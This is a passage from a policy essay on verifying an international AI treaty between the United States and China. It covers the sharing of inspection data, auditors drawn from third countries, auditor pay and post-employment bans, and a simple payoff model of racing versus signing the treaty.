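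A challenge would also need the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of sites in their own country. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to watch each other mainly with their own intelligence services, and the draft forbids states from interfering with that monitoring or hiding from it.

The rules on sharing findings conflict. After a challenge inspection, inspectors may pass to the Council only what is relevant to the treaty. But the next part of the same article requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, including inspection results and lists of chips, and forbids it to filter anything, even though filtering is the purpose of a trusted intermediary. The IAEA may give its Board specific information only as far as its work requires, whereas this body would give every other country's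 declarations to the two strongest AI powers. Models get more protection, since the technical body would test them itself and would normally give governments no more than a summary of the results. But its director-general could share details with governments or the public if he judged this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

Scher and colleagues openly describe another use for this information. They want states to gather their AI chips in declared buildings partly because that would make the chips easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Their draft agreement allows military attacks as a last resort against a state trying to build superintelligence. It lists the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 among its precedents. A government that remembers how Washington used UNSCOM would see that list as a reason to keep inspectors out.

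The draft does allow less foreign access at sensitive sites such as military data centres, where verification would rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues concede that other states may find this unfair. It may also be unavoidable, because the two governments with the most secret data centres must agree first.

### Borrowed citizens

Baker and colleagues focus on technical methods and say little about institutions, but they set out the basic tradeoff in using a third party. An inspected state may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal information or tamper with equipment. However, a third party would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. Governments could share intelligence with it, though UNSCOM's history shows that they may want intelligence in return.

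One suggested compromise is for a national verification office to hire citizens of third countries to interview the other side's staff. An American office might send Brazilian and Swiss interviewers to ask engineers in Beijing whether their company had trained any undeclared models.

This would solve a small part of the problem. A Brazilian interviewer is less likely than an American to have worked for the CIA or to want a job at an American laboratory afterwards. But the US government would still pay her, choose her questions, receive her notes and decide whether to renew her contract. The office would reverse UNMOVIC's approach by hiring people with no loyalty to the United States and putting them under American control. China would gain more if it could choose interviewers from a long list, or if both governments received a copy of every interview.

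Interviewing, at least, is a fairly safe job to give outsiders. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to agreed questions, and an engineer can decline to explain a training method, whereas someone reading the code would see the method anyway.

Chennery and colleagues recommend that each government first oversee its own laboratories while states slowly prepare an international inspectorate. No foreigner would see any secrets in the first stage, so Beijing would learn only what Washington chose to tell it about American laboratories.

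### Pay and the next job

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear inspectors have few private employers to choose from, but an AI auditor skilled enough to find a hidden training run could probably get a job at the company under audit.

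An auditor who hopes to join an AI developer has a conflict of interest while she is still auditing, because she has a reason to go easy on that developer. Once she has joined, she may use what she learned while auditing its competitors. Between rival states this would look much like espionage, even if no intelligence service were involved, because an American who had audited a Chinese laboratory could take its methods to an American one.

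Making AI auditors leave after seven years, as the OPCW does with its inspectors, would add to the problem by regularly sending experienced auditors to look for work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the OPCW already loses expertise because of the limit. With longer contracts, fewer auditors would leave, but a government's favourite could become entrenched.

The proposed ban on taking such jobs for some years after leaving would be fairer if the inspectorate paid auditors during it. Suppose the inspectorate has 100 auditors, about the number of inspectors at the OPCW, and pays each of them $500,000 a year through a seven-year term and a three-year ban.

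Serving auditors: 100 × $500,000 = $50 million a year

Former auditors under the ban: 100 ÷ 7 × 3 = about 43

Their pay: 43 × $500,000 = about $21 million a year

The total is about $71 million, or roughly $430 million if everyone earned $3 million. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars soon, so governments serious about policing them could afford the auditors. Enforcing the ban would be harder, because the auditor's home government would have to stop its own companies from hiring someone who knew a rival's secrets, and it might prefer to ignore such hires.

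### Evaluators at the end of 2026

Outsiders already examine some of the most advanced models, but they do so by invitation. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an American non-profit, have had access to leading American companies' systems. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The same month, American developers signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

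A company that invites an evaluator can effectively reject it later by not inviting it again, without the notice periods in Iran's safeguards agreement. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compared 24 of the IAEA's methods with possible versions for AI and found that voluntary reporting works only as long as companies are willing to report. She suggests that governments can make them more willing by threatening legislation. Compulsory lists of a data centre's hardware would need a central authority that does not yet exist.

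Governments could still learn a good deal from the pledges. An evaluator who works inside a company for a year will find out which records she needs, how often the company refuses her requests, and whether her report changes anything. She will learn much less about working for two governments that distrust each other, because she and the company answer to the same courts and neither is trying to weaken the other's country. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing involves both governments, but talks alone do not give either side access to the other's laboratories.

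Belfield proposed that an international AI agency should grow out of cooperation between government safety institutes. He listed the members of the institutes' network in 2024 as the United States, Britain, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. China had promised to set up an institute but was not a member. Under his proposal, states could import the most advanced chips only after the agency approved their national rules.

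China would have obvious reasons to object to auditors from this group. Most of the members are American allies, and the British institute belongs to the state whose intelligence agency sponsored the clearances of Huawei's reviewers. METR is not part of any government, but its staff live under American law. None of this shows that an individual evaluator would spy, but Iran did not need to show that to reject French and German inspectors. China could justify a refusal better than Iran could, because it had no part in choosing or training these evaluators.

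Threatening to cut off chips might make China accept AI auditors it would otherwise reject, but China would then have the same reason Iraq had to obstruct the visits it feared most.

The United States would object to Chinese auditors as much for fear of losing secrets as for fear of bias. It has accepted a rival's inspectors before, when their access was limited. Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. Both groups checked what left the plants but were not allowed inside. Chinese inspectors would have similarly limited access if they only counted chips at a data centre or checked that its cables were too slow for training. A Chinese auditor who read an American company's training code would see the kind of design secrets that the INF inspectors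 were kept away from.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would put an auditor in that position, but it would also make the secrets she saw less valuable. Approved training runs would be smaller than those behind the leading models of 2025 and would use only methods on a published or shared list, so she should see little that her own side didn't already know. The most valuable secrets would be the more powerful models that companies had trained before the treaty, which could stay in use.

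Evaluators from both countries could begin with models with published weights. Anyone can test those without entering a developer's laboratory, so neither government would have to trust the other's staff with a secret. The evaluators could compare methods and results, and find out whether they disagree about what counts as dangerous before any decision depends on it.

### Shared danger against a decisive lead

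The case for some access starts from the fear that advanced AI could harm everyone, whoever builds it. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that it causes human extinction at around 10%. If that is right, losing a training method to a rival matters much less than knowing that the rival has stopped. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into cooperating. They add that a state which restrains itself alone may fall behind without becoming much safer. Such a state therefore needs to inspect what the other side is doing and accept inspection in return.

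A government might reject auditors because it has so much to gain from building superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues accept that whoever built a superintelligence that obeyed them might gain unrivalled economic and military power. A government that expected to be first would lose more from a leak than any inspected state in this history, since an auditor could remember the one idea its rival was missing and pass it on. The government would also have to stop before it built superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead and might expose sensitive information.

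Politicians in the United States and China already argue this way. Baker and colleagues cite lobbyists who told Congress that strict safety rules would give America's advantage to China, and a Chinese discussion in which failing to develop AI was described as the greatest threat to security.

An example with invented numbers shows where the two cases disagree. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, losing it is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. A treaty is worth 40 and removes the danger, but leaks from inspection reduce its value by 10. The chance of a catastrophe is d, and the leading state thinks it has an 80% chance of winning if none occurs.

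Value of racing = 80 × (1 − d) − 1,000 × d = 80 − 1,080d

Value of the treaty = 40 − 10 = 30

The leader prefers the treaty when d is above about 4.6%, so it should sign at Scher and colleagues' 10% and race at 1%. The trailing state, which has a 20% chance of winning, prefers the treaty at any level of danger. If auditors could be confined so well that leaks lowered the leader's payoff by only 1, its threshold would fall only to 3.8%. Better protection for secrets helps, but in this example the leader refuses mainly to keep its lead.

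A government could reject the example if it doubted that the treaty would remove the danger, since a rival could cheat. It might also think that a careful leader in the race makes a catastrophe less likely, because that leader can use its advantage to slow down and test. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, and they put the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at only about six months. That would leave little time to slow down, but a government that believed those six months would decide the race would guard its lead closely.

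A leader in AI that refused to let anyone read its code could still let inspectors count its chips. The count would reveal little, and the leader might want the same information about its rival even if it had no intention of stopping.
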